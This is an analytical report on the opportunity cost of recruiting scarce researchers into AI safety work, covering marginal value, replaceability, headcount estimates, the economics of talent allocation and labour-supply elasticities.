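# The opportunity cost of moving scarce research talent into AI risk reduction

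## The comparison to be made and the terms it needs

AI risk research, which people in the field mostly call AI safety research, is technical and policy work that aims to make a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence less likely. Researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them, look for ways to keep them under human control, and work out which laws or company rules would help. The field is small and recruits from the same pool of able people as universities, technology companies and the other sciences. Every recruit therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of that researcher's working time.

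A mathematician has two job offers, one from a university that wants her as a number theorist and one from a nonprofit that wants her to work on tests for dangerous AI systems. She would like to do the job that does more good. Her choice adds one researcher to one field or the other, so she needs to compare the marginal value of a researcher in each, meaning the value that one more person adds, rather than the importance of each field as a whole. Marginal value can be far from the average value of the people already at work. Suppose 1,000 researchers produce work worth $1 billion a year, or $1 million each on average. If the earlier arrivals took the most promising problems, the next recruit might add only $200,000. Marginal value can also be higher than the average, as when a young field lacks one particular skill and the recruit has it.

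She also cannot tell which job is worth more to the world by comparing the two salaries. For most jobs, pay is a fair guide to social value, the worth of the work to everyone it affects, because a firm will not keep paying a plumber more than its customers pay for the plumbing. Pay is a poor guide when the people who benefit pay nothing. Anyone may use a published theorem without paying the university, and a lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone alive and many people not yet born, none of whom can be charged for it. Wages therefore understate the value of both jobs by unknown amounts, so if the nonprofit offers $160,000 and the university $100,000, the difference is not evidence that the nonprofit job is worth more.

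Salaries in the grant-funded part of AI safety also reflect what a fairly small number of donors chose to spend. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, grants are the main source of income for most organisations on the nonprofit's job board, and philanthropists had probably given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by the middle of 2026. If donors doubled their budgets, pay would probably rise without the work becoming more valuable. Pay can also overstate social value. Capability research, which makes AI systems more powerful, earns high salaries, but some of it may do net harm if it brings dangerous systems closer before anyone knows how to handle them. For ordinary jobs in the rest of the economy, though, wages remain a usable proxy for social value.

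### Counting the people who move

If the mathematician joins the nonprofit, safety research usually doesn't gain exactly one person, and mathematics usually doesn't lose exactly one, because the nonprofit had other candidates and the university will try to fill its post. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same job equally well, and it applies to both the job she takes and the job she turns down. Her counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. It depends on where the other candidates for both jobs end up.

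Suppose that in 50% of cases the nonprofit would have hired someone else, who now takes an ordinary job, and that in 70% the university finds a mathematician who would otherwise have left for an ordinary job. These figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Step | Safety research | Mathematics | Rest of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves to the nonprofit | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| She displaces another candidate, half the time | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
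| The university refills its post, seven times in ten | 0 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Net change | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

The bottom row adds up to zero, as it must, since moving people between jobs creates nobody. That gives a general rule. Write *a* for the number of researchers that safety research gains and *b* for the number that the old field loses. The rest of the economy then gains *b* − *a*, which is a loss when *a* is the larger. Let *S* be the marginal value of a safety researcher, *F* the marginal value of a researcher in the old field, and *E* the value of a worker elsewhere. Then:

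**Net value = *a* × *S* − *b* × *F* + (*b* − *a*) × *E***

Collecting the terms in *E* gives *a* × (*S* − *E*) − *b* × (*F* − *E*). Each kind of research counts for how much more it is worth than ordinary work, multiplied by the number of researchers really gained or lost. If *E* is $100,000 a year and *F* is $300,000, then with the figures in the table the move breaks even when a safety researcher is worth $220,000. This is less than the mathematician is worth in her old field, because the university replaces her more easily than the nonprofit would have. If the two numbers are swapped, so that *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.5, the break-even value rises to about $433,000. Comparing only *S* with *F* would wrongly put it at $300,000 in both cases.

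The equation counts researchers and treats them as equally able. If the university's second choice is a weaker mathematician, the difference must be counted as a separate loss. Raising *b* to account for it would add a nonexistent worker to the count for the rest of the economy.

The "old field" can also be another branch of AI safety. In a thread about ambition in safety research under Braun's (2026) *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a commenter who posts as Buck judged that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall". He cited the opportunity cost of the people who worked on it. This is one person's opinion and he gave no figures, but he was making the same comparison, with *F* as the value of a researcher in some other branch of safety work.

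Training eases the limit on the number of researchers but does not change the number of people. If a programme turns an office worker into a safety researcher, *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and the gain is *S* − *E* less the cost of the training, which includes the hours of the researchers who teach. If the trainee would otherwise have become a mathematician, *b* is 1 and the old field bears the full loss. This makes it attractive to recruit from places where few people do research. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes such a search, which sampled machine-learning consultancies around the world, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many of their staff could do technical research, and set some firms a work trial lasting several days. The paper notes that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, has supported only several hundred scholars since 2021, while single consulting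 companies employ hundreds of thousands of people. Most of those employees are not researchers, and a firm's total headcount is a very loose upper limit on how many it could supply.

Immigration raises one country's supply of research talent but leaves the world's unchanged. The effect on that country can be large. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) finds that America and China are extending their lead in training and attracting the best AI researchers, while Europe is losing ground. Even a government that counts only its own residents would overstate its benefit if it treated the recruit as pure gain. Had the mathematician stayed at a university abroad, the host country could have used her theorems for free, so it shares in the loss of that work.

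### Who is deciding

A researcher choosing a job controls only her own move. She often knows things nobody else does, such as what she would work on if she stayed and who might get her post. She seldom knows who came second for the job she is offered, so she has to rely on the employer, which has its own reasons to tell her she is hard to replace. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for the large funder Coefficient Giving, lukeprog (2026) writes that when a strong candidate turns the organisation down, the result is often one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one. In the terms above, this means *a* is close to 1. The writer Scott Alexander replied that organisations which plead for applicants then turn away thousands of very smart people. Both claims can be true if few applicants clear the employer's high bar, but then lukeprog's claim holds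 only for those few.

A funder controls money and, through it, the number of posts or training places. It needs to know how many researchers each extra post actually adds, which depends on how strongly workers and employers respond to pay (economists measure these responses as elasticities). The money also has an opportunity cost. Alexander named five organisations that he thought could put another $10 million to good use, and lukeprog replied that a group can do good with more money and still fall short of the return that Coefficient Giving expects from its next grant. Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion from its main donor to AI work in 2026 and described its own staff time as the tighter limit.

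A second argument under the same post shows how easily people confuse average and marginal quantities. Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, divided his estimate of 1,400 people in the field by about 50 full-time grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. This seemed to him a light load, and he suggested that some grantmakers should perhaps do direct work instead. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as cb objected that the relevant number is how many more people could be working on the problem if somebody found and funded them. cb is right about which quantity the decision needs, though nobody in the exchange could estimate it. Abramovitch's ratio is still useful as a warning, because a field cannot consist mainly of grantmakers.

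A government sets research budgets, and it can also change visa rules and hire researchers itself. Its decisions may move hundreds of people at once and shift pay across whole fields. The value of adding one researcher to AI risk research at its current size is not enough to judge such decisions, because that value may fall considerably between the first recruit and the five-hundredth. A government also has to decide whose benefits to count, since both mathematics and a lower risk of catastrophe benefit people far outside its borders.

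### How many people work on AI risk

The marginal value of a safety researcher depends partly on how many there already are. The usual starting point is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in other AI safety work such as policy and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) Its count for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 other.

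McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 67 active technical ones and 49 non-technical ones. For each, he looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many people to count. The largest technical entry is the British government's AI Security Institute, with 50 people. Among the leading AI companies, he put Anthropic at 40, Google DeepMind at 30 and OpenAI at 15.

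The method leaves out people who do safety research in university departments outside the listed groups, and company staff who spend only part of their time on safety research. When readers questioned the company figures, McAleese agreed that they might be too low. The method also overcounts non-technical staff, because it includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and 15 at the Ada Lovelace Institute, and both organizations work on many questions about AI besides catastrophe.

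The rise from 400 to 1,100 is also a poor measure of growth, because the later list includes organisations that the earlier one missed. One reader noticed that the new analysis had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true present number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the count, or 900 to 1,200 technical researchers. But part of the upward revision came from a change of method, which weakens the inference. McAleese now assigns each organisation its present size in every year since its founding, so he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the figures for the early years and probably makes his fitted growth rate for technical staff, 21 percent a year, too low.

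The figure for 2022 is uncertain. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated about 400, with a 90 percent interval from 200 to 1,000. He combined three methods, whose central estimates for technical researchers were 196, 267 and 580. The highest came from the method that explicitly allowed for academics, which suggests that McAleese's main omission is large. One of Hilton's three methods reused McAleese's earlier list, so their agreement on 400 is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

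Nobody appears to have repeated the organisation-by-organisation count since 2025. Abramovitch's May 2026 estimate of 1,400 extends McAleese's growth curve, and cb thought it too low because it misses company staff and academics. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, gives her tally as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI. McAleese counted only 25 people at OpenAI, including policy staff. The gap probably has more to do with definitions than with hiring, since Olson's figure may include people who moderate content or handle everyday misuse.

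80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the highest estimate, "a few thousand people" working on major AI risks, and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that might seek power. This estimate is a judgement with no published tally to support it. Still, the known omissions are large enough that 1,100 is better treated as a low figure for 2026 than as a central one, and something like 3,000 is reasonable if academics and part-time contributors are included. Hilton thought the difference between 300 and 400 too small to change anyone's decision, and he was surely right on the question of whether the world neglects the problem. A factor of three is harder to dismiss, because one recruit enlarges a field of 1,100 by about 0.09 percent and a field of 3,000 by about 0.03 percent. If each newcomer adds less as the field grows, that difference directly affects *S*.

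## What economics has found about where the most talented people work

So far we have counted the mathematician as one researcher wherever she goes. Economists who study talent would object that in some jobs a slightly more talented person produces far more than the next one. They have also asked whether high pay draws the most talented people into the jobs where they do the most good. Their answers bear on the marginal values *S* and *F* and on the head counts *a* and *b*. Very little of this work concerns AI, and much of it measures success by growth in national income, so we need to adapt it somewhat to use it here.

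### Why the ablest people crowd into a few occupations

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, built a model in which everyone either runs a firm or works in one. People differ in a single number, their ability *A*. A worker earns *w* × *A*, where *w* is the wage for one unit of ability. The owner of a firm earns:

**Profit = *k* × *A* × *q*(*H*) − *w* × *H***

Here *k* is the technology that everyone shares, *H* is the total ability of the people the owner hires, and *q*(*H*) is a production function that rises more and more slowly as *H* grows. For a given workforce, the owner's ability multiplies revenue but doesn't change the wage bill, so profit rises faster than ability. An abler owner also hires more people, so her ability raises the output of a larger firm. If *q* is the square root of *H*, for instance, doubling an owner's ability quadruples her profit,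 while doubling a worker's ability only doubles his pay. Everyone above a certain ability therefore runs a firm, and everyone else takes a job.

In the model, the economy grows because each generation copies the technology of the previous generation's best firm for free. The new *k* equals the old *k* multiplied by the ability of the ablest owner, so if her ability is 1.5, the economy grows by 50 percent in a generation. This rule is extreme, since the second-ablest owner has no effect on growth. But it includes the fact that matters most for research, which is that an innovator earns nothing when other people later use her idea.

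In Murphy and colleagues' model, private career choices work out well when there is only one kind of firm, because the ablest person runs a firm anyway, but not when there are two industries. Progress would then be fastest if the ablest person led one industry and the second-ablest led the other. But if firms can grow larger in one industry, the second-ablest person earns more as a runner-up there than as the leader of the other, and so do the third and fourth. They all join the industry with larger firms, where only the ablest person speeds up progress, and the other industry gets a much weaker leader. Murphy and colleagues grant that talented people may gain from working near each other, but they see no reason why pay should bring the right number of them together in the right industry.

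The model also includes rent seeking, which means trying to capture existing wealth instead of creating more. Bribes and lobbying for a monopoly are examples. Rent seekers take a fixed share of all profits, divide it among themselves according to ability, and can also hire helpers. The ablest people go wherever they can expand furthest before returns fall off. If they go into business, rent seeking lowers income once but does not slow growth. If they become rent seekers, a less able person leads the best firm and growth is permanently lower. Suppose the ablest person, with ability 1.5, becomes a rent seeker and the best remaining owner has ability 1.4. After three generations, technology is about 19 percent behind where it would have been.

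Murphy and colleagues argue that three conditions attract the most able people in real labour markets: a large market, work that one person can do on a large scale, and a contract that lets her keep much of the value she adds. A surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, whereas an inventor can put her idea into a product and sell it to everyone. Large teams attract fewer stars because nobody can tell who contributed what. The chemist Lavoisier worked mainly as a tax collector because that job offered the ablest people in eighteenth-century France the largest rewards. Murphy and colleagues admit that few jobs are purely productive or purely rent seeking. They think financial traders, for example, earn most of their money at the expense of less astute traders, even though trading makes prices more accurate.

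### Engineers, lawyers and Roman water mills

To test the model, Murphy and colleagues compared growth in income per person from 1970 to 1985 with what college students were studying in 1970. They used the share of students in engineering as a stand-in for entrepreneurship and the share in law as a stand-in for rent seeking. They made this comparison for 91 countries, then repeated it for the 55 with at least 10,000 students, where the data are probably better and study abroad matters less.

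The table shows the change in annual growth, in percentage points, associated with a ten-percentage-point higher share of students in each subject. Standard errors, which measure each estimate's uncertainty, are in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is hard to distinguish from zero.

| Subject and controls | 91 countries | 55 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering, allowing only for income in 1960 | +0.54 (0.27) | +1.25 (0.37) |
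| Engineering, with further controls | −0.10 (0.23) | +0.54 (0.34) |
| Law, allowing only for income in 1960 | −0.31 (0.25) | −0.65 (0.49) |
| Law, with further controls | −0.24 (0.20) | −0.78 (0.40) |

Further controls for private investment, primary schooling, government consumption, and revolutions and coups eliminate the effect of engineering in the full sample and reduce it by more than half in the smaller one. Countries with many engineering students also invested more and sent more children to school, either of which could explain their growth. Growth may also draw students into engineering, since expanding industry offers engineers good jobs. The estimates for law are all negative, but at best they are borderline statistically significant.

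Enrolment also fits the theory poorly, because the model is about where the most able people go and a count of students doesn't measure ability. Lawyers do different work in different countries, and some of it, such as enforcing contracts, helps business. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what ultimately causes these relationships, yet in the same conclusion they write that lawyers are bad for growth and engineers are good for it. Their data show a correlation, which cannot support that claim, so the paper's model is more useful than its data.

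Baumol (1990) independently reached much the same conclusion from historical evidence in *Entrepreneurship*. He defined entrepreneurs as people who are ingenious at adding to their own wealth, power and prestige. Their activities can be productive, such as introducing a better product; unproductive, such as rent-seeking; or destructive, such as raising a private army. He argued that the number of such people varies somewhat between societies, but what they do varies much more, because each society's rules reward different activities.

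In ancient Rome a man of standing could get rich from land, moneylending or political office, but he lost prestige if he went into trade or industry, and former slaves did much of that work. Engineers in Alexandria built a steam engine and used it to open the doors of a temple. The Romans had the water mill by the first century BC but made little use of it for several hundred years. In Song-dynasty China the largest rewards went to the few hundred men who passed the imperial examinations, held every three years. In the early Middle Ages European barons grew rich by seizing each other's land, and they applied their ingenuity to castles and armour. Then towns won protection from arbitrary taxation and seizure, and Cistercian monks and others built mills in large numbers. By the early fourteenth century, according to one historian Baumol cites, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine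 in Paris.

These cases fit the theory, but Baumol chose them himself and relied on other people's histories, some of which historians dispute. He says that none of the evidence is conclusive. The cases are fairly persuasive evidence that rewards influence what ambitious people do, but they show much less about how much growth a society loses when rewards draw those people into less productive work. The more useful lesson for a funder of AI risk research may be about prestige. The Roman upper classes avoided trade even though it could be profitable, so higher salaries alone may not attract people who would lose standing in their profession by moving.

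### People who never reach the work they are best at

Murphy and colleagues rank everyone on one scale of talent, whereas in the Roy model, which A. D. Roy set out in 1951, each person has a separate level of talent for every occupation and chooses the one that pays them best. Suppose a woman could produce $150,000 a year as a doctor or $100,000 as a secretary, so she would choose medicine. If discrimination takes away 40 percent of her pay as a doctor, medicine pays her only $90,000, so she becomes a secretary and the economy loses $50,000 a year.

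Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2019), in *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth*, used this model to estimate what such barriers once cost the United States. In 1960 white men made up 94 percent of the country's doctors and lawyers, and by 2010 their share had fallen to 62 percent. In the model, the share of a group that enters an occupation depends on the reward there compared with the rewards everywhere else:

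**Share in occupation *i* = (reward in *i*)^θ ÷ sum of (reward)^θ over all occupations**

The exponent θ (theta) is high when each person's talents are similar across occupations, so that small differences in reward change many people's choice of occupation. The authors' main estimate is 2. At that value, a barrier that halves a group's reward in one small occupation cuts the group's share there to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The authors inferred the size of the barriers from who worked where and what they earned. They assumed that the innate talents of women and black men, relative to those of white men, did not change between 1960 and 2010.

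Under the paper's main assumptions, falling barriers account for 41.5 percent of the growth in market output per person over those fifty years. On their own, falling barriers to acquiring skills account for 36 percent, and falling discrimination at work accounts for 8 percent. The total is lower if people's talents are more alike across jobs (32 percent with θ at 4) or if half of all workers choose jobs by taste instead of talent (28 percent). If everyone chooses by taste, falling barriers account for only 6 percent, but this rises to about 20 percent if changing social norms are also counted. The authors' range of 20 to 40 percent reflects these results. They estimate that about a fifth of people choose by taste, which puts their best figure near the top of the range.

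Much of the gain came from women moving from unpaid work at home into paid jobs, rather than from able people moving between careers. Falling barriers explain 24 percent of the growth in market output per worker, and 33 percent of the growth in output per person once the value of work at home is included. An earlier draft by Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues (2013) put the share of growth in output per worker at 15 to 20 percent. These estimates depend on modelling choices, but every version with a realistic amount of sorting by talent gives a large number.

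The Roy calculation also values each job by what it adds to market output. A woman who leaves secretarial work to become a lawyer raises output in this model, whereas Murphy and colleagues would worry that she had become a rent seeker. Hsieh and colleagues therefore measured how much a country loses when people cannot enter the jobs that suit them. They did not test whether the best-paid jobs are the most useful, so their result cannot show whether society should want more mathematicians or more safety researchers.

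Inventors are closer to the people a safety organisation wants to hire. Celik (2023), in *Does the Cream Always Rise to the Top?*, linked everyone who obtained a US patent between 1976 and 2006 to the 1930 census by surname. He could not identify the inventors' own parents, so he used the income and education of people who had the same surname two or three generations earlier. High surname income in 1930 strongly predicted who would become an inventor, while surname education barely did. But among those who became inventors, people with historically educated surnames produced more and better inventions, and surname income made no difference.

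Celik's explanation is that training places are scarce and rich families spend money on credentials that win a place without making anyone a better inventor. In his model, ending that spending would raise the growth rate by a tenth, for instance from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. This estimate depends on two assumptions that critics could question: that the spending teaches nothing useful, and that a family's past education partly reflects inherited ability. The finding that people from higher-income families are more likely to become inventors is more secure. Celik notes that Bell and co-authors (2019) also found this in US social security data.

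In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaulé (2020) found a similar loss among people who had already shown talent. They tracked the careers of contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Higher scorers went on to publish more mathematics, but among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries published less than those from rich countries. Publication records don't show what the contestants who published less did instead, and some of them may have done work of equal value.

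These results strengthen the case for recruiting outside the usual universities and companies, because they give reason to expect good recruits there. But much of the gain in Celik's model comes from giving scarce places to better people rather than from adding places. Even if it advertised widely, a safety programme that chose applicants by their credentials could repeat the mistake he describes and give places to less talented people.

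### What happens when a star leaves or arrives

Some economists have studied what happens when a field suddenly loses or gains its best people. Sudden deaths are useful to study because, unlike job changes, they seldom have anything to do with how well the field is going. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, examined 112 eminent academics who died early and unexpectedly. Their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover, so a star's value to a field exceeds that of her own publications. The losses depended more on how close a collaborator's ideas were to the star's than on whether the two had worked in the same building or had social ties.

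Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happens to a whole field after a star scientist dies. Their sample was 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, 452 of whom died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. They then compared the change in each subfield after the star's death with the change over the same years in similar subfields whose star was still alive. They excluded the star's own papers because losing those would automatically produce a fall.

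After a star scientist died, papers by her former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, while papers by people who had never worked with her rose by 8.6 percent. Collaborators write only a minority of the papers in most subfields, so total output rose by about 5 percent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Research grants followed the same pattern. The increase among outsiders was largest for the most highly cited papers, and it came mostly from scientists who had been working in other fields. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader while she was alive. There was little sign that stars had kept them out by controlling funding or journals, although close collaborators sometimes did so after the star's death.

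The finding lowers the expected loss to a large field when a leading researcher leaves it, but not to zero. The field still loses her own papers, and the scientists who move in to replace her leave gaps in the fields they came from. Unlike a researcher who has died, a mathematician who changes jobs can reduce the loss by answering her old colleagues' questions, though she may also increase it by persuading some of them to follow her. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences with a different pattern of collaboration, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small.

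When the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated, and some settled in the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) studied how these arrivals affected American mathematicians. Because Soviet mathematics had developed in some isolation and was strong in particular areas, they could compare Americans who worked in those areas with Americans who worked elsewhere. They report that the Americans facing the new competition became less productive, and that more of them moved to lower-ranked universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that mathematics as a whole grew much.

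The wave of excellent Soviet newcomers probably failed to help American mathematicians because universities had few extra posts to offer, so each Soviet mathematician who got a post left an American without one. This would explain the apparent conflict with the research on deaths, which suggests that stars make their colleagues more productive. The newcomers may well have spread new ideas, but the competition for jobs outweighed that benefit. In the terms of this report, *a* was well below 1, even though the newcomers were outstanding. The same would happen in AI risk research if able people arrived faster than organisations could create posts and find supervisors for them. Extra money for posts would change the result, which is one reason an estimate of *a* for a single recruit may differ from one for a newly funded post.

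### How far the findings apply to AI risk research

Most of the research above distinguishes work that adds to what an economy produces from work that only moves wealth from one person to another. AI risk research fits neither group well. If it succeeds, people keep things that a catastrophe would have destroyed, including their lives. An engineer who maintains a flood barrier does similar work. In a year without a flood, her work doesn't raise national income, and an economist who looked only at growth would think her time wasted. The model of Murphy and colleagues includes no catastrophe to prevent, so moving the ablest business owner into safety research would slow growth in that model just as much as moving her into tax collection.

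For this reason, none of the growth figures can serve as an estimate of *S*, including the coefficients on engineers, the 20 to 40 percent from Hsieh and colleagues, and Celik's 10 percent. They have some use on the other side of the comparison, since the mathematician's old field may contribute to growth through ideas that other people use for free. But they describe whole countries and large groups, so nobody could use them to estimate the value of one person's departure.

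The gap between pay and social value is the finding that best carries over to safety research, because it follows from who receives the benefits and does not depend on any of the regressions. The gap may even be wider for safety research than for invention, since an inventor can patent a product. Employers also can't observe which of their researchers prevented a disaster. The reasoning of Murphy and colleagues implies that able people will choose work whose results are easy to reward over work whose results are so hard to observe. Donors can pay for what they can observe, such as papers and degrees, but this encourages the spending on credentials that Celik describes. The gap also doesn't prove that any particular safety project is worth more than it pays. Some projects may reduce no risk, and some proposed safety rules might mainly protect established companies from new competitors, which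 Baumol would have called unproductive.

Researchers probably differ greatly in productivity in AI safety too, though the evidence for such large differences comes from papers, citations and patents. A method for testing or controlling AI systems resembles the shared technology in the model, since every AI company could adopt it once one person had found it. Even a slightly better method could therefore matter a great deal, but it would have less effect if few companies chose to use it or if it worked only on one company's systems. The most productive safety researchers are also harder to identify, because no one has measured how a highly cited safety paper changes the chance of catastrophe.

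Exceptional talent alone is not an argument for moving. If the mathematician is exceptional at research in general, both *S* and *F* are higher for her than for an average researcher. Suppose an average researcher's work is worth $400,000 a year in safety and $300,000 in mathematics, and she is five times as productive in both. The difference grows from $100,000 to $500,000 in favor of safety, but it would grow just as much in favor of mathematics if that were the more valuable field. Her talents also may not transfer, a possibility the Roy model allows for. If she is five times as productive as others in number theory but average in safety research, her old field loses $1.5 million of work a year for a gain of $400,000 in safety, before any adjustment for replacements.

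The argument about crowding applies only in part. If many of the most talented people work in a few well-paid fields, one more may add little there and might add more in a field with few people of similar ability. But in the model this happens because only the best person in each industry affects progress. Mathematics and medicine have thousands of separate problems, and the hundredth-best researcher may be the best person working on one of them. The weaker conclusion, that pay will not spread talented people across fields in the most useful way, still seems sound. The gain from moving someone from a crowded field to a neglected one depends on how quickly returns fall in each, which cannot be calculated from the model.

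Spillovers between colleagues should exist in safety research as well, since researchers there also build on each other's ideas. The size of the effect is unknown, and part of it may be harmful, because a better understanding of how AI systems work could also help capability researchers.

The finding about outsiders is the hardest to apply to AI risk research. American medical schools employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, so when a leader died, many trained people could move into her subfield. AI risk research has perhaps 1,100 to 3,000 people, spread over many topics. If a leading researcher left one of its smaller branches, finding a successor might take a long time. A large science may therefore recover faster from losing a star to safety research than a safety team would from losing one of its own. That would make *b* smaller for the large science than for the safety team,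 though nobody has measured the difference.

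## Estimating how many researchers one recruit or one funded post adds

The calculation for the mathematician used an invented figure for *a*, the number of researchers safety research gains when she joins. Economists can estimate *a* from two elasticities. The elasticity of labour supply, σ (sigma), is the percentage change in the number of people willing to do a job when its pay rises by one percent. The elasticity of labour demand, δ (delta), is the percentage fall in the number of people employers want to hire when pay rises by one percent.

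### One more worker, or one more post

Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers at $200,000 a year, with a supply elasticity (σ) of 0.5 and a demand elasticity (δ) of 1.5. If one more qualified person wants to join, the field has 1,001 willing workers for 1,000 jobs, and pay falls by 0.05 percent, or $100 a year, until the two numbers match. At the lower pay, employers want 0.75 more researchers (1.5 × 0.05 percent of 1,000), and 0.25 of a researcher leaves for other work (0.5 × 0.05 percent of 1,000). The newcomer therefore raises employment in the field by 0.75 of a researcher.

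The same steps work for any field. If it employs *N* people and pay falls by a fraction *x*, employers create δ × *N* × *x* jobs and σ × *N* × *x* people leave. Those two amounts must add up to the one person who arrived, so *N* × *x* equals 1 ÷ (σ + δ). Therefore:

**Researchers added by one recruit = δ ÷ (σ + δ)**

Now suppose that nobody new turns up, but a donor pays for one more post. The field has 1,001 jobs and 1,000 workers, so pay rises by $100. The higher pay attracts 0.25 of a researcher from outside, and other employers give up the remaining 0.75 because researchers have become more expensive. In general:

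**Researchers added by one funded post = σ ÷ (σ + δ)**

The two fractions always add up to one. Where few people respond to higher pay, a recruit adds a lot and a donor's money mostly raises salaries. In the example, the donor spends $200,000 a year and adds a quarter of a researcher, or $800,000 a year per additional researcher. The $100 rise also costs the field's employers about $100,000 a year in total.

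| Supply elasticity (σ) | Demand elasticity (δ) | One recruit adds | One funded post adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, 2014) treats the fractions as averages, because no employer hires three quarters of a researcher and hardly any would notice a $100 change in pay. Most newcomers change nobody else's plans, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a post. If 1,000 newcomers would together create 750 jobs, each creates 0.75 on average, and a person who can't tell whether she will be the one who leads to a new post should use that average.

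δ is easier to guess in AI safety because much of the field runs on grants. If donors fix the total amount they will spend on salaries, a one percent rise in pay means they can fund about one percent fewer staff, so δ is 1. If σ is 0.5, a recruit then adds two thirds of a researcher. If the donors raise the budget by 10 percent, the number of researchers rises by only about 3 percent and their pay by nearly 7 percent.

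The first formula also gives *b*, the number of researchers the old field loses. When the mathematician leaves her university, mathematicians become slightly scarcer and more expensive, so some others enter the field or stay in it. Employment in mathematics therefore falls by δ ÷ (σ + δ), using the elasticities for mathematics. If these were the same as in safety research, *a* and *b* would both be 0.75, the rest of the economy would neither gain nor lose anyone, and her move would be worth 0.75 × (*S* − *F*).

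### How scientists respond to pay

The best-known evidence on scientists comes from American government spending on research and development (R&D). Most R&D spending is salaries, so Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared government R&D spending with the pay of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. He found that pay rose significantly when spending did. The effect was strongest in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Postrel, in *rerouting the pork barrel*, points out that Goolsbee's results show no such rise for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. This makes it less likely that engineers' pay was rising everywhere for some other reason.

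Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high, which would mean that between a quarter and a third of the apparent extra research was really higher pay. He also pointed out that companies without government money had to pay the higher salaries too, so public funding pushed out some private research. A donor to AI safety would likewise push out some research at other safety organisations if the supply of researchers were tight.

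His figures imply that a smaller share of the new money went into pay than the two thirds in the fixed-budget example. Either 0.5 is a little low for scientists in general, or much of R&D spending went on equipment and other things whose price didn't rise.

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, considers the extreme case where σ is zero. Spending on research equals the number of researchers multiplied by their pay, so if the number cannot change, all new spending goes into higher pay. A firm that wins a grant can still hire more people, which makes the policy look successful to that firm, but its new staff come from other firms. The same could happen in AI safety, where each organisation can report that a grant let it grow while the field stays the same size.

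Romer estimated how many more workers a country would need to expand its R&D. American national income was then about $10 trillion a year. Raising R&D spending by one percent of that, or $100 billion, would have required about 500,000 more R&D workers, at $200,000 to employ and equip each. He doubted that universities would supply them, partly because students knew so little about what scientists earned. When his research assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for application material, none sent information on graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools included it in the first packet.

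Romer assumed zero elasticity to simplify the argument, rather than estimating it. The assumption is also too pessimistic over longer periods. Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen studied the American market for engineers and found that career prospects do affect whether students choose engineering. These students take years to reach employers, since a first degree takes about four years and a doctorate another four to eight. Established scientists could move faster, but they are reluctant to. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered money for particular topics. He found that it took a substantial amount to shift a scientist's work even slightly.

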